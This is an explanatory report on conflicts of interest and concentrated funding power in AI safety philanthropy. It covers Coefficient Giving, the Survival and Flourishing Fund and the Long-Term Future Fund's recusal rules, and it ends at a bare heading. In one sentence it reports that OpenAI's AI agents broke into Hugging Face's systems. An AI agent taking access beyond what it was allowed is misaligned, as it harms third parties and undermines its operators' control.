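# Safeguards against conflicts of interest and concentrated influence in AI safety organisations and funders

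## Who pays for AI safety work and how conflicts of interest arise

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Its researchers study how AI models behave, test new models for dangerous abilities and advise governments on rules. Little of this work has paying customers, so it depends on gifts and grants. Most of that money comes from a handful of wealthy donors, and a growing part comes from AI companies and the people who founded, backed or worked for them. Many of these people know one another well. Some are married to each other, some have shared houses, and several have moved between funders and companies.

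Outsiders have reason to worry about how the AI safety field chooses its research questions and methods. Someone who decides on a grant or a safety test may have a private stake in the result. Even where nobody does, the opinions of very few people can determine what hundreds of researchers work on.

### The payers

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of the couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna also chairs Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's write-up of a talk with Tuna. For most of its history, Coefficient Giving worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to its article *The story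 behind our new name*. When it announced the name change, it said it aimed to serve more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures supplied a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, as its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. In each grant round, outside evaluators called recommenders score the applications, and Tallinn publishes philanthropic priorities to guide the round. Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round, which recommended $34.33 million in grants, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. According to the fund's call for 2026 applications, nearly every application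 needs approval from "speculators" before the recommenders look at it, and Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers picks the speculators.

AI companies pay too, directly and through the fortunes they create. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in OpenAI. When Anthropic listed on the stock market, KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the company had pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders said they would give away 80% of their equity. A good part of that money may go to safety work, since many Anthropic founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism (The New Indian Express, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026), a movement whose favoured causes include AI safety. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the largest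 charitable organisations in the world.

Governments provide the rest of the funding, sometimes jointly with private funders. The US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme in formal partnership with Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay critical of the field's finances. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself and pays outside researchers.

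The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest for people who seek or give money in the field, gives rough funding totals for AI safety alone as of summer 2026. Many are guesses based on public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Where the money comes from, or how it moves | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $400 million | $1 billion |
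| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | Regranting: other people get budgets and make grants on their own judgment | $6 million | $6 million |

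The forecasts may be unreliable. The Longview figure is double that for the first half of the year, and Berger warned in March that Coefficient Giving's AI spending might not rise dramatically in 2026.

### The recipients

Tallinn's 2025 funding round covered nearly every kind of organisation in the field. The recommended grants, some of them conditional on matching gifts from other donors, included $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $919,000 for FAR AI, both research nonprofits. The list also included university groups at Oxford and Toronto, and policy groups, with $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI and about $1 million for a technology policy centre at the RAND Corporation. Evaluators, which test AI models or check a developer's safety claims, were on the list too. The recommendations included $548,000 for METR, which tests the most powerful models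 for dangerous abilities, and $311,000 for SaferAI, which grades AI companies on how they manage risk.

One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. Redwood Research is a research nonprofit funded largely by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called in Redwood as one of two outside investigators (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), so the research grant in effect also paid for an accident investigator.

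### Conflict of interest and concentrated influence

A conflict of interest is a private interest or relationship that could bias someone's official decision, or reasonably appear to. It exists even if nobody ever does anything wrong. For example, Berger's letter praises an early grant to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and adds in a footnote that his wife joined its staff in December 2025. Berger runs the funder and his household receives a salary from the grantee, so he has a conflict of interest even if it has never affected a grant.

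The words about appearance are there because outsiders can see who made a decision and what ties that person had, but not how they made it. In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged "conflicts" of interest on an AI panel after the news site Byline Times had looked into the panel's backers. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close links to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Such links damage a panel's credibility even if all its judgments are sound.

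Concentrated influence is a separate problem from conflicts of interest. It arises from funder concentration, the degree to which a field's or organisation's money comes from few sources. If one donor supplies half of a field's money, work that the donor finds uninteresting will struggle to get funded, even if the donor owns no AI shares and has no friends among the applicants. Something close to this has happened. By early 2025, Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many right-leaning American think tanks and research on whether digital minds could be sentient. Such decisions can leave people without their main funder even if nobody gains privately from them.

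Anyone who designs safeguards has to distinguish conflicts of interest from concentrated influence, because the remedies differ and can work against each other. Recusal, which means withdrawing from a decision because of a conflict, does not reduce concentration, because a colleague decides instead and the same donor still pays. Bringing in new donors does reduce concentration, but if they are shareholders in AI companies, it also adds conflicts of interest.

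### How a payer or a prominent person shapes the agenda

Funders influence research most directly by choosing which grants to make. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team published a request for proposals that set out the research directions it wanted to support, and its spending on technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Researchers whose interests matched the list presumably found it much easier to get funding than others did. Berger seems aware of the danger, since the letter warns against the "strategic funder" trap of fitting grantees into the funder's own vision, "almost like subcontractors".

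Board seats are a less visible source of influence. A director can approve a strategy or replace an executive, and even an adviser without a vote hears plans early and comments on methods. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has input into how SaferAI rates companies, including Anthropic, and that Tallinn, SaferAI's primary funder, attends Anthropic's board as an observer. Some of the essay's totals are unreliable. It puts Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes since 2011 at $336 million, about a third of what the organisation directed in 2025 alone. However, the fund's own grant list confirms that Tallinn funds SaferAI.

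AI companies can also shape safety research without funding it, by deciding which questions outsiders get the means to study. Evaluators can test an unreleased model only if they can run it, and much other safety research needs more computing power than a small nonprofit can buy. METR tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release because those companies choose to allow it, and no law requires them to.

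The prospect of a job at an AI company can influence safety research. Berger writes that some candidates Coefficient Giving tries to recruit see safety work at an AI company as comparably useful, and could earn millions of dollars a year there. A young researcher who wants such an offer has a reason to choose problems the companies care about and to write politely about the companies. How many researchers do this is unknown.

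In the last route, applicants guess what a funder will like and propose that, without the funder doing anything. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety platform, wrote in a 2026 postmortem that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down the founder's request for $1 million, so this account comes from a disappointed applicant, and funders also turn down projects because they are weak. But applicants can tailor their proposals to a funder whether or not that refusal was fair. This route is also the hardest to guard against, because a project that nobody proposed, unlike a refused grant, leaves no record to review.

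### What the law already requires

Directors of an American charity owe it a duty of care, which means informing themselves and deciding as a prudent person would, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests ahead of their own. State law generally lets a deal between a charity and one of its directors stand if the director disclosed their interest and directors with no stake in the deal approved it, or if the terms were fair.

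Federal tax law is much stricter with private foundations such as Good Ventures, which typically get their money from one family or company. The self-dealing rules forbid most sales, loans and similar dealings, even at a fair price, between a foundation and its insiders: its large contributors, its managers, their close relatives and the businesses they control. The insider owes a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year the deal stands, and 200% if they then fail to undo it.

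These rules cover a donor who sells a building to the family foundation, but not most of the ties that matter in AI safety. A grant to an independent nonprofit that employs the donor's friend is ordinarily lawful, and the regulations allow benefits to insiders that are "incidental or tenuous". A donor who owns shares in an AI company would probably not break the rules if their foundation funded an evaluator of that company, even if favourable evaluations raised the share price. On its annual form, the tax authority asks charities in general whether they have a conflict-of-interest policy, but federal tax law does not require them to adopt one.

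British law goes somewhat further. Trustees must act only in the charity's interests, and in England and Wales the regulator, the Charity Commission, expects them to identify conflicts, keep them from affecting decisions and record what they did. These include conflicts of loyalty, where a trustee has an obligation to another organisation or person but no money is at stake. Neither country limits how much of a field one donor may fund.

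### The argument over close ties

The best argument against trying to remove every tie between funders and grantees is a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", written for Open Philanthropy by Holden Karnofsky, its leader at the time. The essay argues that a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so a funder should be willing to back projects that will probably fail. If giving works like venture capital, a few huge successes will account for most of the good done. Those projects tend to look unpromising to most people at the start, or somebody else would already have funded them. The few who do see the promise are likely to share the grantmaker's outlook, and people who share an outlook in a small field become friends. Karnofsky lived in the same house as some of them. A rule that made friends recuse themselves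 from advising or applying would therefore exclude some of the people whose judgment Karnofsky valued most, and missing one great project could do more harm than making many small, biased grants.

The field's history gives this some support. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted $250,000 to a side project run by some students, which became MATS. MATS now trains several cohorts a year, each of around 100 researchers, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. An outsider using a checklist might well have declined to fund it, though Berger chose the example with hindsight and did not discuss the failures. Expertise is also scarce, so people qualified to judge proposals often have proposals of their own. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were both recommenders in the Tallinn round that favoured their institute,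 although nearly all of the institute's $1.6 million came from recommenders on a different track.

Karnofsky conceded that when friendship and the case for a grant are entangled, "there's a greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective". Hits-based giving makes that risk worse. If a funder expects nine grants in ten to fail, a run of failures among friends' projects is what it would expect even if it had chosen well, and it may take a decade to tell bold judgment from favouritism. Karnofsky's precautions were to disclose ties to the decision-makers, look hard for opposing views, have key staff learn the issues for themselves, ask how relationships might distort their view, and consult colleagues without such ties. Outsiders cannot check these precautions, because they all operate inside the organisation.

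The argument is a reason for a funder to listen to well-placed friends, but not to let a friend make the decision. A grantmaker can take the advice and let someone else vote, though this causes some delay and loses some context.

Scarce expertise is a reason to tolerate friendships under supervision, because a friend in the field may know things that a stranger doesn't. But it is a poor reason to let someone with a large stake in an AI company choose who inspects that company, because owning shares doesn't help anyone judge which proposal is best. The ties that Karnofsky defended in 2016 were mostly social. Ten years on, Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both "pretty leveraged into AI", though he gives no figures (Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). The new donors from Anthropic and OpenAI plainly are.

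## Measuring dependence on a single funder

New donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving. How much less depends on the share of the field's money it directs now. Published estimates of that share differ, partly because each leaves out different money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives 30 to 40%, while a figure in circulation since early 2025 is more than 50%. Adding up the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s rough totals for the seven funders listed earlier gives 74% for 2025.

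### What the estimates count

The 30 to 40% estimate compares about $336 million in grants since 2017 with "all tracked funding from any source". *Who Funds the Watchdogs* doesn't give that total, but the percentages imply that it is between $840 million and $1.1 billion. The $336 million, already doubtful as a total for all causes, looks low for AI safety too. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update covering the months to August 2026, reports $519 million for 2024 and 2025 alone, across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). Either the essay counts a much narrower range of work or it misses many grants.

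The estimate of more than 50% covers only philanthropy, so it excludes funding from governments and AI companies. It also measures the share provided by Good Ventures, not the share recommended by Coefficient Giving, which advises other donors too. The 74% figure covers a single year and seven funders.

Government and company money probably explains most of the gap. If governments and AI companies together spent as much on safety in 2025 as those seven funders did, counting that money would lower Coefficient Giving's share from 74% to 37%, which is within the essay's range. Nobody outside the companies knows the real amount, because the cost of a safety team is included in its employer's overall accounts.

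Which total to use depends on the question. A researcher who wants to work outside the AI companies can't apply for their payroll money, so the relevant total is philanthropic funding. Someone asking who influences safety research as a whole needs a total that includes the companies' spending.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The warning in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically was therefore soon out of date.

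Coefficient Giving's share may still fall. Under the bulletin's forecasts for 2026, it would supply 57% of the seven funders' money. But that drop comes almost entirely from forecast growth at Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation. If those two only repeated their 2025 spending, Coefficient Giving's share would rise to 82%.

### The Herfindahl index

A single funder's share ignores how the rest of the money divides. Economists who study market concentration use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

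H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share, written as a fraction, and n is the number of funders. If one funder provides all the money, the index is 1, and if ten funders give equal amounts, it is 0.1. Squaring the shares makes large ones count for far more than small ones, so a dozen tiny new donors barely change the index. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index.

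In a hypothetical field, four funders give $70 million, $15 million, $10 million and $5 million a year. The index, which sums the squares of their shares, is 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.525, equivalent to about two equal funders. A new donor then starts giving $50 million a year.

| | Before | Newcomer decides alone | Newcomer follows A's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder A | 70% | 47% | 80%, with the newcomer's money |
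| Funder B | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Funder C | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Funder D | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Newcomer | none | 33% | counted under A |
| Herfindahl index | 0.525 | 0.344 | 0.656 |

The last column is the most worrying. If the newcomer lets funder A choose its grants, there are more donors than before but fewer independent judgments. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year, plus more from dozens of other funders it advises. Anyone measuring the field should therefore calculate the index twice, once by who provides the money and once by who chooses the grants.

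For the seven funders in the bulletin, the index is 0.57 for 2025 and 0.39 for 2026, based on forecasts. American antitrust guidelines from 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated above 0.18 (1,800 on the regulators' scale). That threshold concerns companies' power over prices, so it's only a loose comparison for grants, but both figures are far above it. An index for the whole field can hide higher concentration in some kinds of work. Work on digital minds or right-leaning policy research might have one willing funder or none, so it makes sense to calculate the index for each kind of work as well.

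### One organisation's dependence

The obvious measure of a single organisation's dependence is its largest funder's share of its income. Counting funders is a poor substitute, because one funder can supply most of the money. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced 2025 commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. The grant text copied in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* shows $28.7 million over three years from Coefficient Giving in September 2025. If the total was only slightly above $30 million, that grant made up more than nine-tenths of it.

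To estimate how long an organisation would last if a funder left, a director needs to know its reserves as well as the funder's share of its income. Dividing the reserves, measured in months of normal spending, by the share of income lost gives the number of months. An organisation that gets 80% of its income from one funder and holds three months of reserves would last 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 months. With a year of reserves, it would last 15 months. The calculation assumes that income covered spending before the funder left and that the other donors stay.

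| After the largest funder leaves | Three months of reserves | Twelve months of reserves |
|---|---|---|
| It gave 80%; spending stays the same | 3.75 months | 15 months |
| It gave 80%; spending halves at once | 10 months | 40 months |
| It gave 50%; spending stays the same | 6 months | 24 months |

An organisation probably could not find another funder in 3.75 months. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a new platform for joint funding rounds that are meant to be fairly quick. Applications for its first round closed on 23 August and recommendations were due by 23 October, after which donors had two months to pay. Even an organisation that applied on the last day could wait four months for money, and one that missed the deadline would have to wait for the next round.

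A sensible measure of dependence on a single funder averages several years, because grants can arrive irregularly. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, but the drop may only mean that a grant cycle had ended. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for about 27 months at that rate if all of it was spendable.

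In 2026 two of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. If Redwood spent $35 million a year, the same $6.5 million would last about two months. A large grant can leave an organisation more fragile unless its reserves grow along with its payroll. Kairos, which recruits and supports people entering the field, has a similar problem. It raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and planned to double in size within six months.

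### When Good Ventures withdrew

In June 2024 Good Ventures said it would leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and by default take on no new causes. In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Berger reported the decision and apologised to grantees for the surprise. The announcement didn't name the areas, so readers pieced together a list in the comments: digital minds, wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and gene editing. Right-leaning think tanks also lost their funding, as did groups linked to the rationality community, a largely online network that produced much early AI safety work.

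A grant worth five per cent of the donor's budget could make up most of a recipient's budget. Lightcone Infrastructure runs a conference venue and LessWrong, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), Lightcone was due in 2023 to receive $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for its work beyond LessWrong. After the withdrawal, it expected no more money from Good Ventures. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes an appeal in which Lightcone wrote that, as far as it knew, most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still considered LessWrong well worth funding.

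Lightcone Infrastructure survived on less money. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows about $1.46 million raised towards a goal of $2 million. In July 2026 its head, Oliver Habryka, launched the funding platform described above. Moskovitz, who had stopped funding Lightcone, tentatively offered to give away about $5 million through the platform's first round.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied on the withdrawn money for much of its work over the previous 18 months. According to a reply in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, another foundation, the Navigation Fund, would sustain Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026. Its other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding, and its digital sentience work had some replacement money but no long-term commitments.

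Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025, about 16 months after the withdrawal. According to a later comment under the 2024 update, it would again consider grants for work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. An organisation with 80% dependence on Good Ventures and a year of reserves would have run out of money just before this reversal if the funder's payments had stopped at once.

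### Three people and $140 million

The field also changes when a large funder expands. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025 with only three grant investigators, the staff who examine proposals and recommend whether to fund them. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) put the year's total at over $140 million, or nearly $50 million per investigator. Mendel, one of the three, thought the quality of the grants had held steady as the team grew, though this is the team's own view of its work.

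A colleague's comment under Mendel's post shows how much can depend on one appointment. The colleague wrote that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in theory and in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). The colleague knew those areas less well, and would therefore have been slower to judge proposals and less comfortable defending them. Mendel had been the only candidate still under consideration for the job, so funding for both areas depended partly on whether Mendel accepted the offer.

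Investigators also change what applicants ask for. One researcher approached Mendel for $10,000 of computing power. Mendel encouraged more ambitious plans over several conversations, and the researcher and a colleague then received $1 million and founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. They have said they would probably not have been as ambitious without the grant.

The team's budget has since grown, and its approval process has become shorter. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. The shorter process helps applicants who are running out of money, but it also means that two people can approve a grant larger than many organisations' annual budgets.

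The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts roughly 110 full-time staff at AI safety grantmakers, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI Foundation, with $250 million to give away in 2026, has two. New money will do little to spread decisions among funders if the people able to judge proposals all work at one organisation.

A shortage of investigators also makes refusals hard to interpret. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes advised on Tallinn's grants, asked why good organisations were still short of money if Coefficient Giving had so much. Muehlhauser answered that some fell below its bar, some had received a grant recently, and some were waiting for staff to evaluate them. Others were trying to diversify their funding, and money from other funders was scarcer. An outsider who sees only that a group has no grant can't tell which of these reasons applies.

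### Is this capture?

Capture here means that a field has come to serve its funders at the expense of its stated purpose. Moskovitz and Tuna owe nobody a grant, and it seems unfair to accuse donors of capture because they prefer some causes to others. Moskovitz argued something similar in the comments on the 2024 update, writing that "my apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources". He encouraged other donors to take over the dropped areas and said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board. His AI safety spending rose afterwards. Nothing in the exchange suggests that he or Tuna stood to gain financially.

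Moskovitz wrote that he generally believed the dropped areas were valuable in expectation, but preferred to "leave potential value on the table", so "donors fund what they believe in" doesn't describe his decision very well. Few of his reasons concerned the quality of the research. Most were about the burden of being the funder: attention, stress, political influence and responsibility for what grantees did. He also worried that research on digital minds would make people associate AI safety with "Terminator scenarios". He objected when commenters reduced all this to public relations, and the fuller list of reasons supports his objection.

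Berger confirmed in the same discussion that Good Ventures had made the decision itself and had not deferred to Open Philanthropy on the costs and benefits. Moskovitz also wrote that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough. A donor is entitled to overrule specialist advisers, but in a field with ten equal funders, a group that lost one could still have asked the other nine.

Self-censorship would be closer to actual capture. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claimed that a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts call the episode one-sided, and Habryka's organisation had lost its funding. However, Moskovitz took Habryka's word that there was "empirically a chilling effect" from his decisions, said he had not intended it, and promised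 to try to mitigate it.

This evidence does not support the charge of capture, at least if the charge implies that donors bought conclusions. Concentration is still a concern, because several lines of research lost most of their prospects when two people decided how to use their limited attention, for reasons that many donors would share.

One argument for having a dominant funder came from a commenter on the update, who said that a field with many funders can no longer withhold money from projects that embarrass everyone. The commenter cited the fast grants made with money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Moskovitz replied that spreading projects across funders sometimes reduces some of the risks, but he still wanted more funders.

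### Coefficient Giving's call for more funders

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures supply a concentrated share of the field's philanthropy and that other funders could correct their blind spots. For example, it was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been supporting some of that research. It estimates that it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, partly because Good Ventures won't fund some good work. The estimate comes from an organisation recruiting donors, but the reasoning is plausible. If the biggest funder passes over a strong project for reasons unrelated to its quality, another donor can achieve more by funding it.

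Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If an organisation caps its largest funder at half of its funding, every extra dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from that funder. The cap protects the organisation if that funder suddenly leaves, but it also forces an organisation with no other donors to stay small, however good its work is.

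People still disagree about whether new donors should give through Coefficient Giving. It was already advising more than 20 individual donors in 2025, and usually recommends grants to them individually instead of pooling their money. Habryka argued in the 2024 discussion that staff would keep weighing Moskovitz's reputation whoever was paying, and that a large new donor should hire some of them away. Moskovitz thought that other donors would "genuinely create governance independence". Both could be right, depending on how much the new donor gives. A donor who supplies 5% of a grantmaker's budget has little influence over it, while one who supplies 40% can threaten to leave. A new donor can test this by asking how many of its own grants Good Ventures had declined.

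### What would show that an agenda had bent

None of this shows that researchers have given up questions they consider more important to please a funder. Lists of grants can't show it, because they omit refusals. The surge in technical safety grants in 2025 also came just as better AI models were making some experiments possible for the first time, so researchers might have changed direction without the grants.

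The most useful record would be all of a funder's applications, including the rejected ones, with each proposal's topic and reviewer scores. If proposals with equal scores were funded at very different rates depending on whether the topic might embarrass the donor, that would be strong evidence of the donor's influence. A log of the grants that staff recommended and the donor declined would also help. For 2024, outsiders could use it to see how far Good Ventures departed from its advisers' judgment, which they can now only guess from comment threads.

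Detecting self-censorship requires asking people. An anonymous survey could ask researchers what they would study with five years of unrestricted money, and compare their answers with their latest proposals. It would need a comparison group whose salaries don't depend on grants, such as tenured professors. If a funder publishes a list of priorities, as Coefficient Giving did in early 2025, and only the grant-dependent researchers move towards it, the funding probably influenced them. If both groups move towards it, it is more likely that the evidence changed and the funder noticed too.

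## Disclosure, recusal and divestment in grantmaking

A funder can deal with a conflict of interest in a single grant before paying it out, whereas it may take years to find out whether funders have skewed a whole field's agenda. The person with the conflict can disclose it, withdraw from the decision or, if the conflict is financial, give up the stake. Funders' written policies probably rely so heavily on disclosure because it costs almost nothing, while divestment can be very expensive.

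### Coefficient Giving's policy

Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of a longer internal document, each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, people they have mentored and anyone who supports them financially. Investigators must update it at least once a year, and the funder encourages them to add new conflicts as they arise.

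The legal team reviews the list, consulting the organisation's leaders and sometimes the investigator, and recommends what to do about each conflict. The mildest response is to tell the other people who must approve the grant about the conflict. The team can also ask for an independent reviewer to evaluate the proposal, or for the investigator to leave the investigation. Its choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how biased or unfair the decision might be or look, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. When a grant or renewal comes up, the investigator must make sure their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and any steps required.

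The summary lists no relationship, including marriage, that always requires recusal. The response to a conflict depends partly on who else could do the review, so it is likely to be weakest where staff are scarcest, as in technical safety. Disclosing a conflict to the approvers may also provide little protection, since there is often only one approver.

It is awkward for the legal team to review its own boss's conflict of interest. For example, Berger's wife works at MATS, and the lawyers who would review that tie work for Berger. An outside lawyer, or a board member with no connection to MATS, could review it more credibly.

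Coefficient Giving generally discourages its staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because directors owe the nonprofit loyalty and confidentiality. It suggests that staff attend as observers or send detailed feedback instead, though it allows board seats under certain conditions. The summary Open Philanthropy had online in 2025 had no section on boards. In that version, the legal team also listed "material conflicts" that required investigators to take certain steps, whereas the team now "recommends" steps. The change may be only editorial, since the current text still mentions required steps.

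Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list or trade on important non-public information. The investment rules cover individual shares, bets on prediction markets and impact certificates (tradable claims to the credit for a good project), but not index funds. The summary includes no requirement for staff to sell shares they already own. An investigator with AI shares would have to disclose them, and the legal team could then recommend recusal.

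These rules apply to team members, and the summary has none for donors. Most of the money the team gives away comes from Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Anthropic is one of the companies the team's grantees study.

### Two smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled money from many donors and made mostly small grants, in recent years chiefly for work on AI risk. Its part-time managers often knew the applicants. In 2020 one manager, Oliver Habryka, posted a draft policy, *Request for Feedback*, with unusually exact thresholds. Managers would recuse themselves if an applicant was a close relative, a romantic partner or a partner from the past year. They would only need to publicly disclose a shared house, an older romance that had lasted more than two weeks or three dates, or a close friendship, which the draft put at roughly four hours a month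 together. They wouldn't have to report an ordinary friendship.

Some commenters thought this too lax, and one wanted recusal for close friends and active collaborators. Habryka answered that usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a project, and that they were also the most likely to have ties to it. The managers could spend at most an hour of joint time on each grant. If the expert withdrew, the others would have to reject a good project or take the expert's word for it. If they took the expert's word, their votes would look like independent judgments but would be based on trust in a conflicted colleague.

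The critics replied that a recused manager could still supply information, and that colleagues would have to investigate more themselves. One pointed out that the policy achieves nothing if the conflicted manager still effectively makes the decision.

The fund later moved towards the critics' position. Its next working policy made recusal the default when an applicant was a manager's partner, housemate, close friend or close colleague. The manager would take no part in the discussion or the vote, and would lose access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write freely. The manager could still answer questions, as an outside referee would. If nobody else could judge the application, the fund would consider passing it to another good grantmaker before deciding on it despite the conflict. But managers no longer had to disclose anything to the public.

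| | Coefficient Giving | Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 draft | Long-Term Future Fund, later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A romantic partner applies | Case by case | Recusal | Recusal by default |
| A close friend or housemate applies | Case by case | Disclosure, but may vote | Recusal by default |
| Who hears of the conflict | Legal team, manager and approvers | Other fund managers | The fund's chair, or the executive director if the chair has the conflict |
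| Disclosure to the public | Not by default | Yes, for many ties | Optional |

The later policy is the best model of the three, because colleagues can still use what the expert knows while somebody else decides. It also protects privacy by letting managers report a conflict without saying whether it is a romance or a friendship. But the head of the organisation that ran the fund later wrote that, in practice, conflicted managers often went ahead as usual, or joined the discussion and gave up only their vote.

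The fund faced another conflict as it closed in 2026. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform. Lightcone waived its fees on that money, 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators, to avoid any perception of a conflict. But a young platform benefits from handling more money even without fees, and Habryka still planned to take part in the round.

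The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has automated part of its recusal. Its speculators approve early grants from a budget, which grows if recommenders later judge those grants to be valuable. Five of the nine recommenders SFF named for 2025 are also on its list of speculators. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, when the software values a speculator's early grants, it deletes any scores that person gave as a recommender, so nobody can increase their own budget by scoring their own grants highly.

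For other ties, the fund relies on the recommenders. In a 2021 round, they declared their conflicts at the start and voted on them. A conflicted recommender could answer questions about an applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund that applicant. Applicants lost little, because one other enthusiastic recommender was enough to get them money. Outsiders can't check how well the rule works, since three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 chose to remain anonymous.

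A newer arrangement has weaker protection. In 2026 the company that helps carry out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants invited organisations it had funded or worked with to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants, some in the organisations' own line of work. Nine took part, including FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, both funded by Tallinn the year before. The fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes their opinions as purely advisory. But five of the nine are anonymous, and the company shows their individual answers only to its staff and funders. The description contains no recusal rule, so an applicant could lose a grant partly because of a competitor's comments and never find out.

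The donor can also make grants outside this process. In the second half of 2023, recommenders proposed $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported that Tallinn had already given the group $1 million on his own initiative. Tallinn and Tegmark had both helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which co-funded the round but gave Tegmark's group nothing in it. Tallinn was free to make the $1 million grant, but recusal among recommenders could not have affected it.

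### The end of public disclosure in 2017

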